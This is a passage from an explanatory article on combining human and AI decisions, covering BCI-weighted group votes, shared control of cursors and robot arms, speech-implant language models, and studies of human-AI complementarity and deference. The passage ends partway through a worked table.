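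One likely reason is that the weights were only a rough guide to which source was right. The BCI's median estimate was 0.85 when participants were right and 0.75 when they were wrong. The network's median weight was 0.83 when it was right and 0.79 when it was wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant. These gaps are small compared with how much the weights varied between pictures. A weight of 0.8 from the BCI also isn't necessarily equivalent to 0.8 from the network, because the BCI estimates a probability and the network's weight comes from a formula that the researchers chose.

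Valeriani and Poli expect the person to win most disagreements with the network. They concede that this may not produce the most accurate decisions, but they think it would make people more willing to work with the network and that letting humans decide unclear cases is ethically simpler.

Using probabilities as weights also gives guesses too much influence. Someone who is purely guessing on a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of being right, so even a perfectly calibrated BCI would give that guess a weight of 0.5. Suppose one voter is 95% sure that the target is present, and two others are each 55% sure that it is absent. The two near-guesses add up to 1.10 and outweigh the 0.95. Multiplying odds, as in the well example, gives 19 to 1 for "present" against about 1.5 to 1 for "absent", so the confident voter wins. That is the better answer if all three are well calibrated and have independent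 evidence.

The stage at which the AI votes also matters. Valeriani and Poli paired every person with the network and then took a majority vote among the pairs. These groups were less accurate than groups in which the network had a single vote, and the larger they were, the more targets they missed. Pairing had counted the network's tendency to miss targets once for every person.

### Votes that cannot wait

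Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues (2021), in *Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making*, adapted the vote for decisions that can't wait for everyone to answer. Their rule makes each person's vote and weight depend on the time *t*:

$$d_{\text{group}}(t)=\operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{p=1}^{m}w_p(t)\,d_p(t)\right)$$

Anyone who has not yet answered counts as zero, so the group's answer is at first the fastest person's answer. The computer recalculates the group's answer every 100 milliseconds as other people click, and it updates the weights again when people report how confident they feel.

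The researchers ran two simulations with ten participants each, one set in a dark corridor and the other at a military outpost at night. Participants judged whether a figure was wearing a helmet or a cap, and the researchers again assembled the groups afterwards. With BCI-weighted votes, group accuracy rose over time and then levelled off, often before everyone had answered. With unweighted votes, accuracy sometimes fell as more people answered, because the best performers were often the fastest.

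No AI system voted in these simulations. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept that computer vision might do such a job better, but argue that a human must stay involved in military decisions that could kill people. An anytime rule limits that involvement, because if the system acts on the answer available after half a second, a slower member who would have changed the result has no say in it.

### Sharing control of a movement

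Steering a cursor or a robot arm takes a continuous stream of small commands, and shared control blends the person's commands with the AI's as they arrive. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the usual formula:

$$u_{\text{final}}=(1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{person}}+\alpha\,u_{\text{AI}}$$

Each *u* is a command, such as a speed and direction, and α is the AI's share of control, from 0 (the person has full control) to 1 (the AI does). If the two commands are equal and opposite, the one with the larger share prevails. Some designs fix α, while others adjust it from moment to moment, usually raising it as the AI becomes more confident about the person's goal.

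The best-known recent example is a study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Four people wearing EEG caps took part, three without motor impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down (UCLA Samueli, *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent*, 2025). The paralysed participant moved a cursor left, right or up by attempting to move his left leg, his right leg or both, and down by staying still (Lee, Lee and colleagues, *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, preprint, 2024). The researchers also tested two other people with spinal cord injuries for a day each, but could not decode their attempted leg movements well enough to include them. The results therefore apply to people whose EEG the decoder can already read fairly well.

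In the cursor task, participants had to reach one of eight targets arranged in a circle and stay on it for half a second. The AI did not know which target the researchers had asked for. It saw only the cursor's position, its path so far and the person's decoded command. From these it assigned a strength to each possible target, and each target then pulled on the cursor rather like an electric charge. The software set the cursor's velocity as:

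$$v=0.6\,v_{\text{person}}+0.3\,v_{\text{AI}}$$

The person therefore had twice the AI's weight. The weights determine who wins a single step, but the AI can still win over a whole movement, because an EEG decoder is noisy and the AI's pull can be steady. Suppose the person wants to go left, but the decoder reads "left" only 60% of the time and "right" the other 40%. Over many steps, the person's contribution averages 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.12 to the left. If the AI pulls steadily to the right at full strength, it contributes 0.3, and the cursor drifts right.

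*Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) reports that the AI raised the number of targets hit per minute 3.9-fold for the paralysed participant and 2.1-fold for the others. The study's preprint reported slightly larger gains of 4.3-fold and 2.3-fold.

Most of the improvement came at the end of each movement. With the AI's help, the median time participants spent trying to settle on the target after first touching it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05 seconds. They did not first touch the target significantly sooner.

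### How much of the success was the AI's

The division of labour was different in the robot-arm tasks. The person steered the arm over a table, and software used a camera to find coloured blocks and the crosses where they belonged. The AI picked up a block whenever the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of it, and put the block down when the arm came within the same distance of a cross. Strictly speaking, this is a handover and not a blend, since the AI took over completely for each grasp.

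UCLA Samueli reports that the paralysed participant moved four blocks in about six and a half minutes with the AI and could not complete the task without it. In the preprint, 93% of his blocks ended up in the right place, which corresponds to 26 of 28 over seven attempts. The three other participants got every block to the right place.

Lee and colleagues give results for this four-block task only with the AI switched on. Their direct comparison used a simpler task, in which the person had to move one block to one cross and any mistake counted as a failure. The supplement to the published paper gives the number of successful attempts:

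| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed participant | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Unimpaired participant H1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Unimpaired participant H2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Unimpaired participant H4 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The paralysed participant's 10 out of 32 is very different from 93%, probably because the four-block task allowed corrections. He could return a wrong block to where he had found it, or move a misplaced one, and only the final positions counted towards the 93%. The 93% figure is arguably the fairer measure of everyday usefulness, since people at home can usually try again. But it measures the whole process of making and fixing mistakes, so it shows little about how often the pair got things right first time.

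The person chose the block and the cross, and the AI did all the grasping and placing. Moving the arm to a random block and then a random cross would succeed on average once in 16 attempts, or twice in 32. The paralysed participant succeeded ten times in 32, so he was clearly directing the arm, although not very precisely.

The comparison may somewhat exaggerate what the AI added. Without it, participants had to hold the arm roughly still for four seconds to trigger a grasp, which is hard with a noisy EEG signal. A BCI that could also decode a separate "grab now" command might have done better than the one tested, even without AI. Lee and colleagues also told participants whether the AI was on so that they could adjust how they steered, and participants' expectations could have affected the results. But the differences were so large for all four people that it is implausible that these two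 problems explain all of the AI's apparent benefit.

### When the AI infers the wrong goal

Lee and colleagues note that the cursor AI inferred the right target in every successful trial, because otherwise the cursor would never have reached it. This is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't measure how often the AI guessed wrong along the way. After a wrong guess, the person had to keep steering until the cursor's path changed the AI's estimate. If that took more than 24 seconds, the trial failed.

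Wrong inferences were easier to see with the robot arm. In four of the paralysed participant's seven attempts at the four-block task, the AI used both the direction in which he was steering and the distance to each object. Twice it failed to put a block down on a cross that the arm had reached, which delayed him by about 18 seconds in one case and 11 in the other. Another time, it passed over the correct block and picked up a wrong one. In the other three attempts, the AI used distance alone. That rule is more predictable, but the arm will pick up a block if it merely passes too close to it.

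The AI also would put a block down only on a cross or back where it had started, so a participant could not leave one at the edge of the table. Lee and colleagues say that in a task without definite goals, such as freehand drawing, the AI should switch off and leave the person with an ordinary BCI. Real situations are often harder to classify. Someone reaching across a table may want the cup, or may want to push it aside to get a letter.

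Letting α rise with the AI's confidence helps when that confidence is well calibrated. When it isn't, the AI takes the most control when it is confidently wrong, and a person with a weak or noisy signal may be unable to override it. Farhadi and colleagues say that accurate inference can make the assistance feel like an extension of the user's will, while poor inference produces frustrating conflicts between the user and the assistance.

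### Completing a sentence

A speech implant also combines two sources, its neural decoder and its language model, although its user may experience only one. In a typical design, the score of a candidate sentence *s* is:

$$\text{score}(s)=\log P(\text{signals}\mid s)+\lambda\log P(s)$$

The first term is the neural evidence, or how probable the recorded signals would be if the person were trying to say *s*. The second is the language model's estimate of how probable *s* is without the signals. The constant λ sets how much weight the language model's estimate gets, and the system outputs the sentence with the highest score. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so when λ is 1 the formula is the odds rule from the well example, with the language model supplying the prior odds.

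Suppose a woman who keeps goats tries to say "Where is my goat?" The mouth makes "goat" and "coat" in almost the same way, so the decoder finds both plausible but favours "goat" by 0.7 to 0.3. The language model has learned from text in which people lose their coats far more often than their goats. It gives "coat" a probability of 0.02 after "Where is my" and "goat" a probability of 0.0005. With λ set to 1 and natural logarithms, the scores are:

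| | Neural evidence | Language model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| goat | log 0.7 = −0.36 | log 0.0005 = −7.60 | −7.96 |
| coat | log 0.3 = −1.20 | log 0.02 = −3.91 | −5.12 |

The screen shows "Where is my coat?" The brain signals gave odds of 7 to 3 for "goat", the right word, but the language model gave odds of 40 to 1 for "coat", so "coat" wins by about 17 to 1. For "goat" to win, the designers would have to reduce λ, the weight on the language model, to below about 0.23.

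Reducing λ that far would be a bad idea for most users, because people usually mean the more likely word and the language model corrects many more errors than it introduces. But the errors it introduces are mainly in unusual sentences, which are often the hardest for a listener to guess. A model trained on the woman's own messages, which mention the goats, might get this sentence right.

The balance also depends on how confident the neural decoder is. If it had favoured "goat" by 99 to 1, the total would have favoured "goat" by about 2.5 to 1, overriding the language model. That helps when the decoder is right, but a decoder that is always nearly certain leaves the language model little chance to correct its mistakes. The rule works well only if the decoder is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

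*Prototyping Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text*, a paper from a workshop at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, reports that current systems' probabilities carry some information about confidence but don't reliably separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. To test how much this matters, the researchers used the correct text to alter the decoder's probabilities, making some versions overconfident, some unsure in the right places, and some with better alternatives. Better calibration substantially improved the final text, even though the decoder's preferred answer stayed the same.

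A working implant couldn't use this method because it wouldn't have the correct text in advance. The experiment therefore shows the size of the possible gain, but not how to achieve it. The researchers conclude that a neural decoder should pass on both its uncertainty and its most useful alternatives. In the goat example, the language model could choose sensibly only because the decoder had passed on two candidates. If the decoder had passed on only "coat", the model couldn't have recovered the right word, however much context it had about goats.

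### Whether the person can see and stop the AI's part

The person's chance to object depends on how each system is built as much as on the rule it uses to combine its sources.

| | What the person sees before the AI's part takes effect | How the person can object |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote | Nothing, unless the designers add a display | By changing their own vote, if there is time |
| Blended cursor | No preview, but they can watch the cursor move | By steering the other way |
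| Automatic grasp | No preview | By putting the block back afterwards |
| Completed sentence | The whole sentence, if the system waits before sending or speaking it | By correcting or rejecting the text |

The weighted vote gives the person the least control. They choose their answer but not their weight, which the BCI reads from brain activity that they can't easily inspect or change. A person who knows they were guessing can't tell the computer unless it asks. Reporting their confidence takes people up to a few seconds, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that it made the BCI's estimates more useful. They got the best results by combining EEG, response times and reported confidence.

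Speech completion gives the person the best chance to object, but the displayed sentence doesn't show what the AI contributed. The screen shows "coat" with no sign that the brain signals favoured "goat". Highlighting words with a low combined score wouldn't help, because the combined rule gives "coat" a probability of about 94%. It would be more useful to highlight words where the decoder and the language model favoured different words. Showing these differences matters for deciding whose words the sentence contains, and would matter more if the implant spoke each sentence aloud immediately.

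Another option is to require the person's agreement before each step. *Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG and vision-guided autonomous whole-arm exoskeleton control* describes a motorised arm support that helps its wearer to drink. The wearer starts each movement with a brain signal (EEG) or an eye movement, and the machine then carries it out. Seven able-bodied men tested it by reaching for a cup, grasping it, drinking, moving it back and releasing it. They took 2.1 seconds on average to start each step, which adds about ten seconds to a drink. Participants started three quarters of the steps within 1.9 seconds when using eye movements, compared with 4.1 seconds when using EEG.

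Confirmation through a BCI is only as reliable as the decoder. If the decoder misses a "yes", the person has to try again, but if it detects one that the person never gave, the machine acts without permission while appearing to have it. Systems that use the brain's response to a mistake as an automatic veto depend on the decoder in the same way.

In some systems, the machine can veto the person. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* found that designers had mainly used shared control for emergency stops, obstacle avoidance and partly automatic navigation. Few users would object if a brain-controlled wheelchair overrode them to stop at the top of a staircase. This override is easy to justify because stopping is usually safe and the command to keep going was probably a decoding error, but choosing a different destination for the user would need a much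 stronger justification.

It is less clear how much checking people want. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, a 2026 editorial, describes work by Douglas and colleagues in which giving robots more autonomy significantly reduced users' workload without making them less accurate or efficient. But *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier research in which users preferred more control, even though a more autonomous machine could outperform them. A designer could try to reduce workload while preserving control by letting the machine handle steps that are easy to undo, such as moving a cursor, and having it ask for confirmation before steps that aren't, such as sending a message or tipping a hot drink towards someone's mouth.

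## Whether the pair decides better than its better member

In the face-recognition experiment, one person with the network was more accurate than one person alone, but anyone running such a search would also want to know whether the pair is more accurate than the network alone.

Complementarity means that the pair performs better than both the person alone and the AI alone:

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{pair}}>\max(\text{accuracy}_{\text{person}},\ \text{accuracy}_{\text{AI}})$$

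Much more often, the person does better with the AI than without it, which is a weaker result than complementarity. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call this weaker result "human augmentation" and complementarity "human-AI synergy". They illustrate the difference with two tasks that one research team ran with the same interface, the same participant pool and equally accurate AI.

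| | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI raised people's accuracy on hotel reviews by 14 percentage points, but they would have done even better by copying all its answers. The bird task is the only one in which the pair did better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

The definition concerns results over many cases and doesn't specify where the answers come from. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that the pair's answer need not match what either member first proposed. The decision to drill the well could therefore contribute to complementarity, but one successful well would not be enough to establish it.

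Some linked pairs outperform their better member almost by design. In the UCLA robot-arm task, the paralysed participant knew the goal, the AI could carry out the grasp, and neither could do the other's job. A speech implant's language model likewise has no information about what its user wants to say until the brain signals arrive. Beating the better member is much harder when both answer the same question, as in the face search, and one could replace the other.

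### Why no fixed rule is safe

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, studied rules that take each member's probability that the answer is "yes" and return a "yes" or "no". They assumed that every member is calibrated and that a rule always gives the same output for the same probabilities. They required only that the rule never be less accurate than the *less* accurate member, whatever cases it is used on. They proved that any rule meeting this requirement must in effect always follow the same member.

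The theorem allows one real exception. The rule may instead follow another member who gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, because a calibrated member who is certain is never wrong.

Suppose a person and an AI system each judge the same 15 cases, answering either 90% or 40% for each one. The last two columns show two ways the cases could turn out.

| Person says | AI says | Cases | True answer is "yes": set A | True answer is "yes": set B |
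|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 90% | 40% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 40% | 90% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 40% | 40% | 4 | 2 | 1 |

In set A, the person says 90% ten times, and the answer is "yes" in nine of them. The person says 40% five times, and the answer is "yes" in two. So the person is perfectly calibrated, and so is the AI. If each answers "yes" at 90% and "no" at 40%, each is right in 12 cases out of 15, or 80%.

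The two members disagree in only two cases. A rule that follows the more confident member answers "yes" in both, since 90% is further from 50% than 40% is. Both answers are wrong in set A, so the pair's accuracy drops to 73%, below either member's. Averaging the probabilities gives 65% and multiplying the odds gives 86%, so those rules also answer "yes" and have the same accuracy. Someone who knew from past records that the right answer is "no" when the members disagree would get both cases right and reach 87%.

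That knowledge would backfire in set B, where disagreement means "yes".

| When the members disagree | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the person | 80% | 80% |
| Follow the AI | 80% | 80% |
| Follow the more confident member | 73% | 87% |
| Answer "no" | 87% | 73% |

Each member has the same record in both sets. When it gives "yes" a probability of 90%, the answer is "yes" in nine cases out of ten, and when it gives 40%, the answer is "yes" in two out of five. No amount of information about the person alone and the AI alone could show which set the pair is facing. Only the rules that always follow one member are safe in both sets, and they can never do better than that member.

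The general proof builds a trap for every other rule. Suppose a rule answers "yes" when the person says 90% and the AI says 40%, so that it overrules the AI. Peng and colleagues' method then produces a set of cases like this:

1. In 3 cases, the person says 90%, the AI says 40%, and the answer is "no". The rule gets all of these wrong.
2. In 27 cases, the person says 90%, the AI is certain of "yes", and the answer is "yes". These keep the person calibrated, since 27 of the person's 30 answers at 90% are right.
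3. In 2 cases, the AI says 40%, the person is certain of "yes", and the answer is "yes". These keep the AI calibrated, since two of its five cases at 40% are "yes".

The person makes three mistakes, the AI makes two, and the rule makes at least three, so the rule is worse than the AI and no better than the person. If the rule also overrules the person for some other pair of probabilities, the same method yields a second set in which the rule is worse than the person and no better than the AI. Mixing the two sets in equal shares makes the rule worse than both the person and the AI. A rule can avoid this only if there is one member it never overrules.

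The theorem concerns what a rule can guarantee, and it doesn't show that pairs usually do badly. The cases constructed to make a rule fail are artificial, and a pair using a sensible rule may never encounter anything like them. The theorem also covers only the accuracy of yes-or-no answers. Peng and colleagues note that if the pair reports a probability and is scored by squared error, simple averaging is never worse than the worse member. They add that the theorem does not obviously extend to questions with more than two possible answers.

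They identify two kinds of extra information that let methods for combining opinions succeed. One is knowledge that the members' predictions are independent, which nobody can assume of a person and an AI. The other is a record of how the members' errors are related. A linked pair may find this record easy to collect, because the decoders in the face-recognition experiment already needed practice trials with known answers for each person. The same trials could show whether the person or the network tends to be right when they disagree.

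The record would have to be fairly long. In the 15-case example, only two cases involve disagreement, so 150 cases would yield about 20. The record could also go out of date whenever the AI changes. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues in which updates that made an AI more accurate could make the team less accurate.

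### What experiments up to 2023 found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In all of them, people received the AI's output or advice through ordinary interfaces, not a brain link. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the results. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

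| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better member | −0.23 |
| – in tasks that involved choosing between options | −0.27 |
| – in tasks that involved creating something | +0.19 |
| – where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| – where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

On average, the AI helped people, but the pair did worse than its better member. The gain on creative tasks differed significantly from the loss on decisions, but not from zero, since only 34 of the results came from creative tasks.

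The most useful result here is the split by whether the person or the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggests the same about the bird task. The person had the last word in over 95% of the systems, so when the AI was stronger, the pair could beat it only if the person overruled it mainly when it was wrong. People who do worse than the AI on the task may have no good way to tell when it is wrong.

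The average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular system, because nearly all the variation between results (97.7%) reflected something other than chance. The review also left out tasks that neither member could attempt alone, so it does not cover pairs like the one with the robot arm. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their average was positive but far from statistically significant.

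Neither explanations of the AI's answers nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference overall. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that participants had no chance to learn how to use this information. Experiments typically consisted of a single session, with a median of 30 trials, and didn't tell participants whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

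Berger and colleagues estimate an effect of −0.31 relative to the better member when participants received explanations but no feedback. When participants received both, the estimate is +0.30, but its uncertainty interval includes zero. No study varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from Peng and colleagues' theorem, because people learn from feedback which member tends to be right when the two disagree.

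The meta-analysis is now largely out of date. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that its experiments predate the leading language models and mostly used systems that sort things into categories. But newer AI is stronger on many tasks, and going by the split in the meta-analysis's results, that should make it harder for the pair to outperform its better member, at least for decisions.

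### Results with newer models

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people recruited online, using difficult questions on science, fact-checking, long documents and detecting deception. The AI got 68.9% right, while the majority answer of small groups of people was right 49.9% of the time. The researchers then used both sides' confidence to decide whose answer to take for each question. The best version of this method got 69.3% right, 0.4 percentage points more than the AI alone, but the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

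On 8.9% of the questions, the AI was wrong and the people were right, so someone who always chose correctly between them would have scored about 78%. On the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident, the combination was significantly more accurate than either source in an analysis of individual answers, but not in an analysis of majority answers.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Groups of three people got 62.5% right, and Anthropic's Sonnet model got 65.3%. Choosing the right answer whenever either the group or the model had it would have given 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, models and ways of measuring confidence. Even with the best selection method for each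 combination, picked after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the model, whichever was better.

The main obstacle was that confidence is a weak guide to who is right. When one of Sonnet's answers was correct and another was incorrect, its stated confidence was higher for the correct one about 73% of the time. Agreement within the human groups was higher for the correct answer only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, the AI's confidence predicted correctness no better than guessing.

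In one respect, these studies probably overstate how much a linked pair could gain, since they mostly pooled several people's answers and a linked pair has only one person. Shi and colleagues also chose tasks that models found hard, rejecting those on which a test model scored 70% or more. But the studies may understate the gain in another respect, because the participants were not experts. A radiologist reading an X-ray is more likely to know something the model doesn't than someone recruited online to answer graduate-level physics questions.

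Smaller studies have had mixed results. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order with advice from a language model, and both the person and the model had a recommendation from a conventional algorithm. The pairs scored 0.534 on average, against 0.484 for the better of the person and the model, a gain of about 10% that is very unlikely to be chance. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found no such gain from pooling people's and models' forecasts about business ventures. Adding even the best human forecaster's predictions to the best model's did not improve them, although the people and models never discussed their forecasts. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026), Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues tested teams on whether published social-science results could be reproduced. Teams with AI assistance did no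 better than teams without it.

Complementarity is therefore possible with current AI, but merely putting a person and a capable model together does not reliably produce it.

### When agreement counts twice

A pair can also go wrong when its members agree, as in the earlier case where the geologist and the AI relied on the same survey. Treating such agreement as new evidence is *correlation neglect*, combining sources that share information as if they were independent. Amin and colleagues showed in February 2026 that this can make an informative AI harmful. A person who counts shared evidence twice can decide worse with the AI's advice than without it, which could never happen if they weighed all the evidence perfectly.

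The group's later paper is Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. It treats evidence as a collection of separate cues and defines overlap as:

$$\lambda=\frac{\text{cues that both the person and the AI have}}{\text{cues that the AI has}}$$

If the two are equally capable and "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand, the best way to combine them is:

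$$\text{combined odds}=(\text{person's odds}\times\text{AI's odds})^{1/(1+\lambda)}$$

With no overlap, this is the odds rule from the well example. If each member is 80% confident, the pair should be 94% confident when they share no cues, 86% when they share half, and 80% when they share all of them. A person with complete correlation neglect would say 94% in all three cases.

In the model, counting shared cues twice harms accuracy when the overlap is large and the AI is weak. For example, a person might have 100 equally informative cues and give full weight to the opinion of an AI with 50 cues, 45 of which the person already has. The AI would make this person less accurate, because its five new cues can't make up for counting 45 twice. If 90% of its cues still overlapped with the person's, the AI would need at least 80 cues before its advice helped.

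The loss in accuracy is small, however. According to the model's formula, someone who ignores overlap completely but otherwise gives the AI the right weight loses at most about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy compared with working alone. Counting evidence twice mostly strengthens the answer a person already favours. The larger danger is overconfidence, which matters when an action requires high confidence. A geologist who would drill only if more than 90% confident would go ahead at a mistaken 94% when the evidence supported only 80%.

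Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. In the part they used, each worker gave an answer and a confidence level, saw a response from either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and then gave a final answer. They analyzed 2,199 final answers from 315 workers. Both AI models were well behind the leading systems by the time the paper appeared.

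AI help raised workers' accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4% but did not produce complementarity, in which the pair outperforms both the person and the AI working alone. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% that GPT-4o scored alone. Workers with Llama reached 79.5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from Llama's own 78.7%.

Kong and colleagues' data mostly show workers giving the AI too little weight, only about a quarter of what would be rational under the model. Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026), a news report on the paper, instead emphasizes the danger of an AI echoing what its user already thinks. Workers had little shared information to count twice, because the estimated overlap was about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. At the workers' level of trust, the model predicts harm only when overlap exceeds about 86%. Kong and colleagues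 also rejected the hypothesis that workers ignored overlap completely, though they could not tell how well workers allowed for it.

Workers may have given the AI's evidence low weight partly because they saw only one response to each question. Kong and colleagues measured that evidence by how often the AI answered each question correctly over as many as 50 attempts. Someone who can't tell whether an AI would be right 95% or 55% of the time has good reason to be cautious.

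The researchers also simulated a rule that picked whichever was more likely to be right, the worker's first answer or GPT-4o's. It followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, compared with the workers' 70%, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers, probably because the workers could read Llama's reasoning and sometimes see that it was bad.

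Exam questions may be an unusually favourable setting for the pair, because the workers and the models knew different things. The overlap in what they knew was about 20% in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. It could be far higher for a doctor and an AI system looking at the same scan.

### Whether a direct link keeps errors apart

A pair can gain more when its members are less often wrong on the same cases. Suppose each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 4% of cases, so always choosing the member who is right would give a score of 96%. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people's errors and a model's, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. At that level, both members would be wrong in about 11% of cases, and the highest possible score would fall to 89%.

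The errors of two different AI models had a correlation of 0.60, higher than the correlation between a person's errors and an AI's. A person may therefore be a more useful partner for an AI than a second AI of similar accuracy. This fits a 2022 theory by Steyvers and colleagues. According to *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), the theory gives conditions under which a person and an AI outperform a team of people or a team of models.

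There is little direct evidence about how a brain link affects this, and the effect probably depends on what the link carries and when. In the face-recognition experiment, participants answered without seeing the network's vote, so any errors they shared with the network occurred because the pictures were hard for both. In a working system, a passive BCI could keep the person's judgment independent of the AI's by recording the person's confidence before the AI's answer appears.

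Experiments with on-screen advice suggest that the separation weakens when the person receives the AI's answer before giving their own. Shi and colleagues gave some participants three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. On items that Sonnet got wrong when tested alone, accuracy was 20.6% with this help and 36.7% without it. Google's Gemini gave a different kind of help, splitting items into smaller questions and usually filling in the answers. On the items Gemini got wrong, accuracy was 21.8% with this help and 36.2% without it. People did better with help on the items that the models got right, so their overall accuracy changed little, but they were less useful as a check on the AI. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions do not prove that the help caused the change.

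A direct link also creates a source of shared error that a screen doesn't. The cursor AI in the UCLA study inferred the person's target partly from the decoded commands. If the decoder mistook "left" for "right", it corrupted both the person's command and the AI's guess about the target. The decoded command and the AI's command could then agree and both be wrong. A pooler that gave the AI the decoded answer before the AI formed its own would have the same weakness, and it might count the resulting agreement as confirmation.

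Personalisation could gradually have a similar effect. An AI trained on one person's notes and past decisions would understand that person better, but it would also learn from the same evidence and might pick up the same mistakes. This is mostly an advantage for a speech implant, because the aim is to say what the user means. But under Kong and colleagues' model, a pair judging whether there is water under a field would do better with an AI trained on what the person doesn't know.

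## When it is reasonable to defer to the machine

People sorting real hotel reviews from fake ones would have scored higher if they had copied all of the AI's answers. Philosophers have long argued over when it is reasonable to defer to an adviser in this way, usually with a doctor, a pastor or a weather forecaster in mind.

Deference means adopting the machine's answer because it is the machine's, in place of one's own assessment. Suppose an AI system's answer is that the rock under a field is soft. A geologist defers by concluding that the rock is soft simply because that is the AI's answer. A geologist who reads the AI's analysis and finds it convincing isn't deferring, because the same analysis would have been just as convincing from anyone else. One whose confidence that the rock is soft rises from 45% to 60% is weighing the answer as one piece of evidence. One who still believes the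 rock is hard, but drills because company rules require it, is obeying, which changes what people do without changing what they think.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is observable behaviour. A person can trust a system without deferring to it, or distrust it and still have to rely on it. They define appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. By that standard, a person who accepts every answer from a highly accurate system is merely complying. The definition suits experimenters who want to measure discernment, but it is too strict as a test of what is reasonable, because someone who can't tell the good answers from the bad ones may have no better policy than accepting them all.

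### Replacing one's own reasons

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends full deference to an epistemic authority, meaning someone more likely than oneself to reach the truth on some subject. According to Zagzebski's preemption thesis, an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces their own reasons on the question rather than adding to them. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, recounts Zagzebski's example of a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops because the law requires it, without weighing their hurry against the cost of a ticket.

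Zagzebski (2017) explains in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* that a person who defers to an authority sets aside their own reasons only within the authority's scope, and those reasons still count towards other beliefs. A geologist who defers to an AI about the rock can still use their own observations to decide where to put the access road.

Zagzebski adapted the thesis from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of political authority. Keren (2014), in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, agrees that an authority's belief replaces one's own reasons, but objects that political authority is a poor model for authority over beliefs. A law can settle what drivers do whatever they think of it, but an adviser whom people merely obey has not changed their beliefs.

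Raz's main argument for replacing one's reasons concerns track records, and it is easy to check with numbers.

### The override threshold

Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time. The person is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. Over 1,000 questions, the results would be:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 675 | 75 |
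| Person wrong | 225 | 25 |

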